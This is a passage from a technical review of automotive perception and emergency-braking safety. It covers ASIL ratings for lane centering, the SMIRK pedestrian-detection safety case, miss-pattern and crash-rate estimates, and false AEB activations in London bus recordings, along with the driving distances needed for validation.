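| Unexpected loss of the system | B | D |
| Improper handover between driver and system | B | D (only if a person can take over) |
| The system impedes other vehicle systems | B | D |

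For an attentive driver, the first two hazards get different grades because they differ in controllability. In its appendices, NHTSA gives both the highest severity (S3) and the highest exposure (E4) for a car at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway. It rates too little steering as simply controllable (C1), which gives ASIL B, and too much steering as difficult to control or uncontrollable (C3), which gives ASIL D.

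A rough calculation shows why. A car is travelling at 120 km/h with 0.95 metres of room on each side, and its driver responds after 0.7 seconds. If the system stops steering on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car drifts outwards, accelerating at 1.1 metres per second squared, and has moved 27 centimetres by the time the driver responds. A correction of 3 metres per second squared relative to the lane stops the drift after another 10 centimetres, well inside the line. If the system instead swerves at 3 metres per second squared, the car has moved 74 centimetres by the time the driver responds and is moving sideways much faster. The same correction stops it after a total of 1.47 metres, about half a metre over the line.

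Becker and colleagues assumed no limit on how hard the system can steer, so their D rating for too much steering is a worst case. They note that some cars cap the torque, for example at 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it. Like the limiter on AEB, the cap makes errors easier to control but also limits correct steering. A car with a low cap cannot follow sharper bends, where it would return control to the driver or run wide.

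Little evidence from the road existed at the time. The team searched complaints to NHTSA and found 12 about lane keeping or lane centering. The largest group concerned systems that were unavailable or did not intervene when needed, the opposite of the complaints that led to the AEB investigations. Twelve complaints are too few to support a comparison, and few cars had such systems then. The team also searched recalls for model years 2002 to 2015 and found none that it could attribute directly to these systems.

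### When switching off is no longer safe

The grades in the right-hand column depend on how drivers behave when they have little to do. An attentive driver can correct the car within a second or so. Becker and colleagues cite reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed but need constant supervision. They also cite research suggesting that a distracted driver may need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. On the bend in the calculation, the car would leave its lane after 1.3 seconds. Molloy and McDermid describe a Peugeot 508 that ran off a motorway onto the verge while its driver sat in the back seat, boasting that a water bottle was driving. The bottle was meant to imitate the pull of a hand on the wheel.

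The usual safeguard is to monitor the driver and switch the system off if nobody seems to be paying attention. Becker and colleagues cite an owner's manual for a system that may alert the driver and disengage within five seconds. In their own analysis, they list this disengagement as an unsafe command because the car stops steering when the driver is least ready to take over. But a system that keeps steering for an inattentive driver lets the misuse continue. A longer warning followed by a controlled stop avoids both problems, although stopping in a live lane creates a new hazard for the traffic behind.

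An LDW system that loses sight of the lines can stop issuing warnings, but a lane centering system can switch off only if an attentive driver is ready to steer. For inattentive Level 2 drivers and for Level 3, Becker and colleagues suggest that the system give adequate notice before handing back control. At Levels 4 and 5 there may be nobody to hand control to, so the car has to keep steering or pull over and stop.

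The electronics have to change accordingly. With an attentive driver, a system that detects a fault and shuts down is generally acceptable. At Levels 4 and 5, the only architecture Becker and colleagues consider generally suitable without further detailed analysis uses spare components of the same type to keep working after any single fault. With three cameras, for example, it can ignore one whose output differs from the other two. This protects against a broken camera, but three identical cameras may well all misidentify the same tar seam as a lane line.

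## A pedestrian-braking prototype: from wrong frames to wrong brakings

Carmakers rarely publish how well a detector must perform before it may control the brakes. Those requirements are public for SMIRK, a research prototype of pedestrian AEB. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released its code, images and the safety case for its pedestrian recognition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real car.

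It is intended only for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. Even so, the safety case required 34 documents, datasets and test results.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

When the radar detects an object, the software calculates the time to collision. If that time is below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians and draw a box around them. If this detector finds one, a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. This network compresses the picture to about a thousand numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy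 suggests that the object is not a pedestrian. If the detection passes this check and some simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes at full force.

The check for unfamiliar objects works only at distances of 10 metres or more, because at closer range it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. Once it has rejected an object, the object stays rejected.

Four seconds is twice the usual threshold. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in that time, but it can stop in 24 metres by braking at 8 metres per second squared. In 19 of 25 simulated encounters, the car never came within 15 metres of the pedestrian. Braking that early makes a collision much easier to avoid, but on a real road it would often annoy drivers who had already noticed the pedestrian. This problem could not show up in the tests, because in every encounter the car would have hit the pedestrian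 if it had not braked.

### Which error the hazard analysis puts first

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. A missed pedestrian is very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking" is also potentially fatal, and they rated its controllability as very low because the driver could not counteract it. They assigned no ASILs and did not rank the hazards explicitly. But if both are S3 with the same exposure, and controllability is C1 for the miss and C3 for ghost braking, the ASIL for ghost braking is two grades higher. The design reflects this priority, since the check for unfamiliar objects, which the developers call the project's main contribution, exists only to prevent ghost braking.

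The high rating for ghost braking fits poorly with SMIRK's intended use, because the danger presumably comes mainly from a vehicle behind, and SMIRK's operating conditions exclude other traffic. The rating makes more sense for a later version on ordinary roads.

The term also has an unusual meaning here. It covers cases where the detector mistakes another object on a collision course, such as a traffic cone or an animal, for a pedestrian. It excludes radar noise. Braking for a large animal would often be right, but the developers assume the car has other systems for that.

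### Numerical requirements and results

The developers translated the two hazards into limits on the detector's errors. Engineers who had not built the detector then tested it on 208,884 simulated images of people and objects not used in its development: a woman in business clothes, a boy, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
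| Detection rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five consecutive images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and its slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

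On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false positives. With the check, it met every limit in the table, but the paper gives two different limits for groups of five images. The written requirement allows 1% of groups to fail, while the results use 3%. With the check, 2.3% of groups failed, which meets only the 3% limit.

The limits are weakly connected to risk. The developers adapted most of them from earlier work on pedestrian detection and took the 93% from a worked example in the method they followed for building the safety case. They confirmed in simulation that the 93% suited their system, but they did not derive any limit from an acceptable number of collisions, the approach used in the ISO 21448 examples.

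### What the check for unfamiliar objects cost

Within 80 metres, the check cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, or about nine new misses for every false positive removed. That may be a reasonable trade-off if drivers really can easily handle the pedestrians the system misses, but the totals don't show where the new misses occurred.

All 2,762 added misses were within 50 metres, where the car has least time to recover. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of them, or 92%. The check's network was trained on three people in casual or office clothes, so it probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object. It cannot distinguish such an object from a person who looks different from those in its training images. The problem did not appear in the developers' earlier tests, where the check added only 20 misses with two people in casual and business casual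 clothes.

Such mistakes are more serious in a moving car when a rejection is permanent, because one wrong rejection based on a single image can prevent braking for the rest of the approach, unless the car has already started to brake.

### False positives that were real people

An image-level false positive is often not a false alarm. The developers scored each detection by dividing the area shared by the detector's box and the true outline box by the total area the two boxes cover, and counted it as correct if the result was at least 0.5. In one of their examples, a pedestrian is only partly in view, and a single visible pixel probably makes the true box much larger. The detector found the person but drew a smaller box, so the detection scored 0.3 and counted as a false positive. Braking would still be right if that person were in the car's path.

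All 23 false positives that remained after the check were of this kind, mostly children far away, so the rate of ghost braking was zero, not 0.015%.

For the detector alone, the per-image rate is misleading in the opposite direction. About 300 of its 330 false positives came from the 5,880 images within 80 metres that contained no pedestrian, a rate of 5%. The published rate is only 0.21% because 96% of the images contained a pedestrian. Many of the images without pedestrians probably showed an empty road, so the detector probably mistook the cubes and pyramids for people more than 5% of the time. On real roads, far more images have no pedestrian than have one, so a rate that depends on this mix does not carry over from the test set.

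### What a simulated test can establish

The large number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because consecutive images from one encounter are nearly identical. The cubes and pyramids appeared in only 40 encounters, and all the pedestrian images show the same three people in 1,848 encounters.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in the simulator. It never braked in 13 scenarios with non-pedestrian objects on a collision course, or in 13 repeats with slightly altered speeds and distances. But a system that braked falsely for one object in ten would still have a 6% chance of passing all 26 runs. The simulated objects were also easy to tell apart from people, and real ones may not be. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every other object had the signature of a simple sphere.

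The simulated scenery barely changes apart from moving clouds, and it contains only what the developers add. It therefore has none of the shadows, steel plates or tar seams suspected of causing errors on real roads, and none of the darkness in which production systems miss most pedestrians. The developers acknowledge that its non-pedestrian examples have very limited diversity.

Two of the 25 scenarios with a pedestrian ended in a collision, and neither collision was caused by a perception error. In both, the system commanded braking as soon as the radar reported a time to collision below 4 seconds. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. Both encounters would have counted as successes in a test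 of the detector alone.

### Patterns of misses

A miss rate per image does not show how the misses are spread over time, so Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose specifying directly which combinations of driving situation and perception errors are dangerous. Each "hazardous misperception pattern" describes a situation, such as approaching a stopped car, in which a particular driving mistake would cause a crash, and the sequences of perception errors that would lead to that mistake. Errors that fit no such pattern do not count against the detector.

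The distance lost to a run of misses is easy to calculate:

distance lost = *n* × *v* / *f*

where *n* is the number of consecutive misses, *v* is the speed and *f* is the number of images per second. At ten images a second, delaying braking by 10 metres takes 12 consecutive misses at 30 km/h, 8 at 50 km/h and 6 at 70 km/h.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. As in the earlier example of late detection, the system needs 0.5 seconds from detection to full braking and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it must detect the pedestrian at least 19 metres away.

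| Consecutive misses | Distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | Stops |
| 4 | 5.6 m | Stops |
| 5 | 6.9 m | 14 km/h |
| 8 | 11.1 m | 33 km/h |
| 12 | 16.7 m | 47 km/h |

Four missed detections in a row do no harm, but a fifth causes a collision. If the same five misses were scattered over the approach, they would probably not affect a system that tracks objects from one image to the next.

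SMIRK's rule about groups of five images is meant to capture this, but it treats two misses in a group the same as five. A run of 12 misses makes 14 overlapping groups fail, so the 3% limit would allow about 325 such runs in the test set, or more than one for every six encounters. A limit on the longest run of misses, set separately for each speed, would match the danger more closely.

#### How memory helps and harms

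Most systems have a tracker that remembers an object for a short time after the detector loses it. Salay and colleagues worked out how this affects an automated car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Their car normally brakes at 2 metres per second squared, starting about 35 metres away, and can brake at no more than 2.9 metres per second squared.

In the worst case, the tracker drops the stopped car when it is 19.65 metres ahead and the moving car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. With no obstacle tracked, the moving car accelerates for 0.48 seconds. When the detector picks up the stopped car again, the moving car is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop. Any longer interruption causes a crash. At ten frames a second, a crash therefore takes five frames without braking. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive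 misses, so the detector must miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames in a row.

Memory helps only after the system has detected the object, so it cannot make up for missed detections of a pedestrian who has just stepped out. It can also prolong a false positive. A tracker that keeps a real car for nine frames can keep a false detection for just as long. At ten frames a second, that is almost a second of needless braking, about the duration at which the motorway false alarms in Oboril and colleagues' study began to matter.

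#### From a miss rate to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues then estimated how often 14 misses would occur. Their laser-scanner detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. They assumed that misses are independent and that an approach ends in a crash whenever the detector misses the car in 14 or more frames, out of at most 55. This gives about one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 km if the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the risk, largely because 67 frames are too few to rule out a high miss rate.

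Oboril and colleagues used the same type of detector but estimated a far higher rate, with a severe collision about every 25 minutes. Their model counts every missed frame as an error. Counting their three misses instead of the 17 missed frames would make it about every 2.4 hours. Salay and colleagues' estimate corresponds to one collision about every 125 hours at 40 km/h. The studies used different recordings, roads and definitions of a crash, so their figures are not directly comparable. But some of the gap surely comes from whether a study treats a single missed frame as enough to cause a collision.

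The independence assumption can make the more optimistic estimate much too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose it misses one stopped car in a thousand in every frame. Its miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the crash rate rises from one in 10,000 approaches to more than one in 1,000. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest specifying dangerous misses by their total duration during an approach, whether in one gap or several. This can be checked against recorded sequences without assuming independence.

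### Vanishing cars and phantom obstacles

Researchers can also deliberately insert errors into a simulation and trace their effect on braking. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) did this for a simulated car with AEB and adaptive cruise control in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. They studied attackers who place objects by the road to confuse a laser scanner, but they inserted the errors such attacks would cause directly into the list of detected objects.

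When the vehicle ahead vanished from that list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of motorway runs, compared with none without inserted errors. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. A tracker like the one in Salay and colleagues' example would have bridged a gap of that length.

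Phantom obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In almost three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. If AEB waited 0.3 seconds before acting, it would avoid most of these brakings, but at 100 km/h it would also start braking 8 metres later for every real hazard. The study tested a similar persistence rule, limits on abrupt changes in braking, and a reduction in speed when perception becomes unstable. Together, these measures reduced both collisions and false emergency braking.

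These percentages measure how severe the consequences are once an error has occurred, not how often errors occur, because the researchers chose when to insert them. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. In the runs without inserted errors, the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking, which should start below 1.2 seconds, happened in 6.1% of these runs. The mechanism is convincing, but the exact rates deserve less weight.

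### Scoring errors by the braking they would force

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score each error by the manoeuvre it would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid it is

*a* = Δ*v*² / 2(*R* − Δ*v* × *t*)

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at 50 km/h needs 2.7 metres per second squared from 40 metres away and 6.1 from 20 metres.

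The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration needed at any moment while it goes undetected. The score for a phantom object is the average deceleration multiplied by its duration, which is the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. For both, a second score is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. In one case, the software missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking would have required at least 10 metres per second squared, the score's maximum, but a gentle lane change at 0.5 would have been enough. The steering score does not account for whether the next lane was free.

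The researchers applied these scores to three perception systems on two public collections of driving recordings. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. In one collection, one system had fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 versus 40,172) but would have caused about 50% more needless braking, because its phantoms lasted longer. The system that combined a camera with a laser scanner had the fewest phantom cars, 3,440, but missed more real cars than the other two.

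The phantom score is a better measure of disruption than of danger. In one scene, a phantom that called for mild braking of 1.5 metres per second squared over 24 frames (12 seconds) scored 17.5. Another that called for 6.4 over three frames scored 9.5, but the short, hard braking is more dangerous for a driver following closely, who has less time to respond. The Tesla complaints, which involved no known crash, support treating the score as a measure of disruption.

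Many of the high scores for missed objects are also wrong. The method's collision check ignores lanes, and in one collection about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's own path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth a closer look but warn against using them to certify safety.

### A brake that waits until the last moment

Pan and colleagues, whose corridor for finding relevant obstacles appeared earlier, also simulated braking decisions at speeds of 3 to 30 km/h. When a vehicle ahead braked, their system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When a pedestrian-sized object crossed the car's path, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and missed the other 24.2%. It braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings, a false positive rate of 1.12%.

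The misses come largely from the precautions against false alarms. In the simulation, the system has no reliable estimate of a new object's motion for the first two scans. After three scans, it no longer brakes merely because something is in the way. From then on, it brakes only if the danger appears urgent in several consecutive scans, and a narrow object crossing the road usually doesn't appear urgent until it is close. Pan and colleagues accept this because the system is a backup, and they expect the car's main software to handle crossings it can detect in time.

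Even the 75.8% success rate is generous, because it counts braking commands, some of which may have come too late to prevent the collision. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the collision would have happened, and only 0.05 seconds before full braking could no longer have prevented it. The simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to begin responding, so many of these commands probably made a collision less severe without preventing it. SMIRK is at the opposite extreme, braking up to 4 seconds ahead.

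As in the invented year of driving, a low false positive rate is less reassuring when real emergencies are rare. The simulation had about two harmless crossings for every avoidable collision, so 97% of its braking commands in these two groups were justified. If a real car with the same error rates met 1,000 harmless crossings for each one that would end in a collision, it would brake falsely about 15 times for every justified braking. The simulation has no vehicle behind the car, so it cannot show how much harm those false brakings would do.

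## City buses in London: finding false brakings in recorded data

Recorded data can show, at least in part, what a vehicle's sensors detected, which owners' complaints cannot. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Gong and Wang (2026) looked for false activations in recordings from 20 Volvo city buses. The buses ran on regular routes in London between December 2023 and May 2026. Gong and Wang say the data came from shadow mode, in which the AEB software logs when it would brake but does not apply the brakes.

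### Why false braking is worse with standing passengers

Becker and colleagues noted in their hazard analysis of a city bus that standing passengers can lose their balance even under gentle braking, but in practice most falls come from hard braking. The research company TRL studied the problem for Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. *Bus Safety Standard* (Dodd, Knight and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier TRL study, which estimated that London's buses brake at 1 to 2 metres per second squared 2.4 billion times a year but attributed only about 6% of falls to such braking. It attributed almost three quarters to braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, which it estimated happens fewer than 45,000 times a year.

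Standing passengers are also more likely to lose their balance when braking builds up quickly, because they need about a second to take a step. In one experiment with a deceleration of 1 m/s², 65% of people kept their balance when the deceleration built up at 1 m/s³, but 2.5% did at 10 m/s³. A slower build-up delays emergency braking, though. With a limit of 6 m/s³, a bus would take 1.25 seconds to reach 7.5 m/s², compared with about 0.5 seconds in a recording of a human driver.

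When AEB brakes hard for a pedestrian, it may save a life but also make some bus passengers fall. A false braking can cause the same falls without protecting anyone, so TfL requires manufacturers to provide evidence that they expect less than one false activation per 600,000 km per vehicle. London's buses cover about 490 million km a year, so a fleet exactly at the limit would brake falsely about 800 times a year.

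The limit came from a model that weighed casualties prevented against casualties caused, using only 400 km of driving data and 80 incidents on CCTV. Dodd and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than a million kilometres and 300 incidents. They found a larger net benefit that depended much less on the false activation rate, and listed a looser limit among the policy options. They also found that bus passengers as a group would still be slightly worse off, because braking would cause them more injuries than AEB prevented. The benefit goes mostly to people outside the bus, which is a reason to keep the limit strict even if AEB reduces casualties overall.

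### From recordings to a list of activations

Each recording in the thesis usually covers one driver's shift and holds about 5,500 signals. The workflow uses a small share of them: the AEB status, the bus's speed and acceleration, the brake and accelerator pedals, the steering angle, and up to 24 objects each from the forward radar and camera.

Software first searches for moments when the AEB status leaves its normal state. It merges episodes less than a second apart and extracts each event with five seconds of data before and after it. An activation qualifies if the status shows partial or full braking, the speed is above 10 km/h and the deceleration reaches 1.5 metres per second squared.

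The thesis describes that deceleration in two different ways. In one, it comes from a model of how hard the bus would have braked, fitted to seven brakings on a test track. In the other, it is the bus's measured deceleration. In shadow mode any measured deceleration comes from the driver, so this version would discard false activations during which the driver kept going, and the count of false activations would be too low.

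Next, the software recomputes time to collision. It matches radar objects to camera objects, ranks them by whether they are in the bus's path and how fast the gap is closing, and follows the most threatening one. It smooths the measurements using later readings as well as earlier ones, which a system braking in real time cannot do. It then calculates time to collision twice, first ignoring relative acceleration and then including it. If a car is 10 metres ahead and the gap closes at a constant 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If the closing speed is also rising by 1 metre per second every second, it is 1.7 seconds.

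This calculation uses the same radar and camera objects that the AEB used. If the sensors consistently report an object that does not exist, the calculation gives it a normal time to collision, and the object can be mistaken for a real hazard.

### Two tests for a false activation

Gong and Wang label an activation false if it meets either of two conditions, both taken from TfL's specification. The first is that the time to collision was longer than

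threshold = max(1.4 seconds, *v*/2*a*)

where *v* is the bus's speed and *a* is 3 metres per second squared. The second term is the time to collision at which braking at *a* just stops the bus before a stationary object. It exceeds 1.4 seconds only above about 30 km/h, and reaches 2.1 seconds at 45 km/h. The second condition is that the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the activation.

Of 3,160 recordings, 117 contained a total of 123 qualifying activations. Gong and Wang labelled 63 of these activations (51%) false.

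| | Activations | Labelled false | Labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision available | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| No time to collision available | 66 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 123 | 63 | 60 |

The 51% depends heavily on the second row. When there is no time to collision, the software treats the first condition as not met, so the label depends only on whether the driver braked. In 60 activations the radar had no object ahead, and 43 of these count as true because the driver was braking. Bus drivers often brake for stops, lights and bends, so braking is weak evidence of an emergency. The 48 activations in the second row are better described as undecided. If all of them were false, the false share would be 90%.

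The driver condition can also err the other way, by labelling useful interventions false. AEB is meant for drivers who have not noticed a hazard and so do not brake. On a bus with working AEB, the condition would therefore label some of the most useful interventions false. It makes more sense in shadow mode, where there was probably no emergency if the driver did nothing and hit nothing. The condition was the only reason for 21 of the 63 events labelled false.

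Many of the others are early reactions to real objects. In 38 activations the bus had a target ahead, on average 10.6 metres away, and the mean time to collision was 1.88 seconds, compared with a threshold of about 1.45 seconds. Triggering slightly later might remove many of these, but it would also delay braking in real emergencies. Preventing activations with no target requires better perception.

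Two buses produced 53 of the 123 activations, including 38 of the 63 false ones, in 11% of the recordings, while six buses produced none. Gong and Wang suggest sensor alignment, software version or route as possible reasons. Only one activation had video, which confirmed its "true" label, so none of the "false" labels could be checked against video.

The thesis does not give the distance driven, so the rate of false activations per kilometre can only be estimated. On the generous assumption that every recording lasted eight hours at an average of 15 km/h, the buses would have covered about 380,000 km, with one false activation every 6,000 km. That rate is a hundred times TfL's limit. Shadow mode is meant to reveal such a high rate before the brakes are connected. According to Volvo Buses' *Braking new ground* (2025), TfL planned to review shadow-mode data before letting Volvo's City Brake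 system act on London's streets.

### Labelling by what happened next

Another way to label an activation is to check whether the predicted collision would have happened. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) does this with data recorded after the activation.

It is hard to tell from a recording whether an activation was false, because the driver may have braked and prevented a collision. The method therefore removes the driver's reaction. It moves the car along the path it really took, but with the acceleration it had at the moment of activation, and moves the other road user exactly as recorded. If their outlines touch, the activation is true, and otherwise it is false. Suppose a car is travelling at a constant 10 metres per second when its AEB activates for a cyclist crossing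 15 metres ahead, and the driver brakes. The method keeps the car moving at 10 metres per second, so it reaches the crossing point after 1.5 seconds. If the cyclist has left the car's path by then, the activation was false.

Betschinske and Peters tested the method on drone recordings of German roads, in which cars covered about 58,600 km. They ran a simple AEB on the recorded movements, with partial braking below 1.6 seconds to collision and full braking below 0.6 seconds. It would have braked 358 times. They dropped 108 events because a vehicle left the drone's view too early, and 46 because of possible data errors. Of the remaining 204, the rule labelled 36 as true and 168 as false.

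Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged the same events from replays. In 73% of cases, all three gave the same answer on whether the braking was justified. On a five-point scale, their answers differed from one another by 0.40 on average and from the rule's by 0.31. The rule's answers therefore matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's, although most events were clearly false brakings, which makes agreement easier.

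The disputed cases show where the rule is too crude. In 21 of the 36 true events, at least one person was neutral or opposed. In 18 of these, slightly less acceleration or very light braking would have avoided the collision. All 15 disputed false events involved passing someone with little room to spare. The method also assumes that the other road user would have moved the same way if the car had not slowed. That is doubtful for a pedestrian who waits to see whether a bus will brake. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to support human labelling rather than replace it.

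They treat missing evidence in the opposite way from the thesis. When the data are not enough to classify an activation, they call it false, so that mistakes make the system look worse than it is. That is the safer default for a manufacturer trying to prove a low false activation rate.

### Emergencies that leave no record

Both methods start from an activation, so neither can find a missed hazard. If the AEB fails to detect a pedestrian, its log looks the same as it would on an empty road.

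Engineers therefore need some other sign that there was an emergency. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner on a test vehicle, can list objects that the production sensors missed, though heavy rain may blind both. Crash reports identify the worst misses, but a small fleet has too few crashes for engineers to learn much from them.

Hard braking by the driver is more common. TRL's early estimate was that London buses brake at 5 metres per second squared or more fewer than 45,000 times a year, which is at most about once every 11,000 km per bus. At that rate, 380,000 km would contain at most about 35 such events, few enough for people to review if the video has been kept. If 20 were real emergencies and the AEB reacted in 18, the estimated miss rate would be 10%. But this sample includes only hazards that the driver noticed, so it leaves out a person in dark clothes whom neither the driver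 nor the camera detected, the case in which a miss does most harm.

A driver who brakes early can also end the danger before the AEB needs to act, in which case the AEB is correct not to brake. To distinguish this from a missed hazard, engineers have to work out what would have happened without the driver's braking, as Betschinske and Peters do for activations.

### What clean kilometres prove

A fleet that drives a long way without a false activation shows only that the rate is below some limit. The formula for test distance in the ISO 21448 example can be rearranged to give that limit. With the same 5% chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, *n* kilometres without a false activation support a claim of fewer than about 3/*n* per kilometre. Three million such kilometres therefore support a claim of fewer than one per million. TfL's limit of one per 600,000 km requires 1.8 million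 km without a false activation, which 20 buses would take about 20 months to drive at the London average of roughly 54,000 km a year per bus.

A test plan can allow for a few false activations if the developers fix the number in advance. The distance then grows.

| False activations allowed | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 600,000 km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 million km |
| 1 | 2.8 million km |
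| 2 | 3.8 million km |
| 3 | 4.7 million km |

A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail such a test. A system with a true rate of one false activation per 1.2 million km, twice as good as required, has a 22% chance of completing 1.8 million km without one. A system ten times as good as required has a 74% chance.

The formula also assumes that all kilometres are alike. In the German recordings, the simple AEB never braked in about 36,000 km on motorways, but 169 of the events came from 602 km driven at intersections. Clean motorway kilometres are therefore almost no evidence of how the system would perform on a city bus. Buses also repeat their routes, so a fleet may pass the same few thousand railings and parked vans over 1.8 million km. A single bus can also produce a large share of the false activations, as one London bus did with 27 of the 63, and clean records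 from other buses would not reveal this.

Labelling also matters here, because a single false activation wrongly labelled true can make a record look clean when it is not. With 48 activations undecided, no one can claim that the record has no false activations.

### Replaying old drives through new software

Developers change the software while the kilometres accumulate, so a record of 1.8 million clean kilometres applies only to the version that drove them. An update that alters how the camera classifies objects may remove old false activations and add new ones. The London recordings span two and a half years, and Gong and Wang mention differing firmware versions but do not break down the results by version, so the 51% may combine results from several versions.

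Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by feeding the recorded data into the new software and counting the times it would have braked. They call this open-loop replay because the recorded vehicle does not respond to the new commands. It works well for the decision to start braking, which depends only on what came before, but it cannot show what would have happened next, such as whether the driver would have overridden the braking.

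The data a vehicle stores determines what engineers can test by replaying it. With lists of detected objects, they can try a later trigger or a different rule for choosing the target. Testing new perception software requires the raw camera images and radar data, which take up far more space. Storing only a few seconds around each old activation saves space, but engineers can use these clips only to check whether an update removes known errors. Finding new false activations elsewhere in the drive requires the whole recording.

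Reusing the same recordings weakens the evidence. If the new software brakes falsely three times in a replay of 1.8 million km and the developers fix all three causes, the 3/*n* bound does not apply to a clean second replay, because they have fitted the software to those recordings. They need kilometres that they did not use for tuning, either held back from the start or newly driven in shadow mode.

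Some updates also require AEB to handle new situations. Sustainable Bus' *Transport for London publishes next-generation safety requirements for buses entering service* reports that TfL's next standard extends AEB to turning. A bus whose AEB ignored pedestrians beside it at junctions could not brake falsely for them, so the absence of false brakings there is no evidence that the new function will avoid them. Replaying the recorded data could provide that evidence only if the old sensors covered the area into which the bus turned. Otherwise, the count of kilometres without false braking has to restart from zero for turning.
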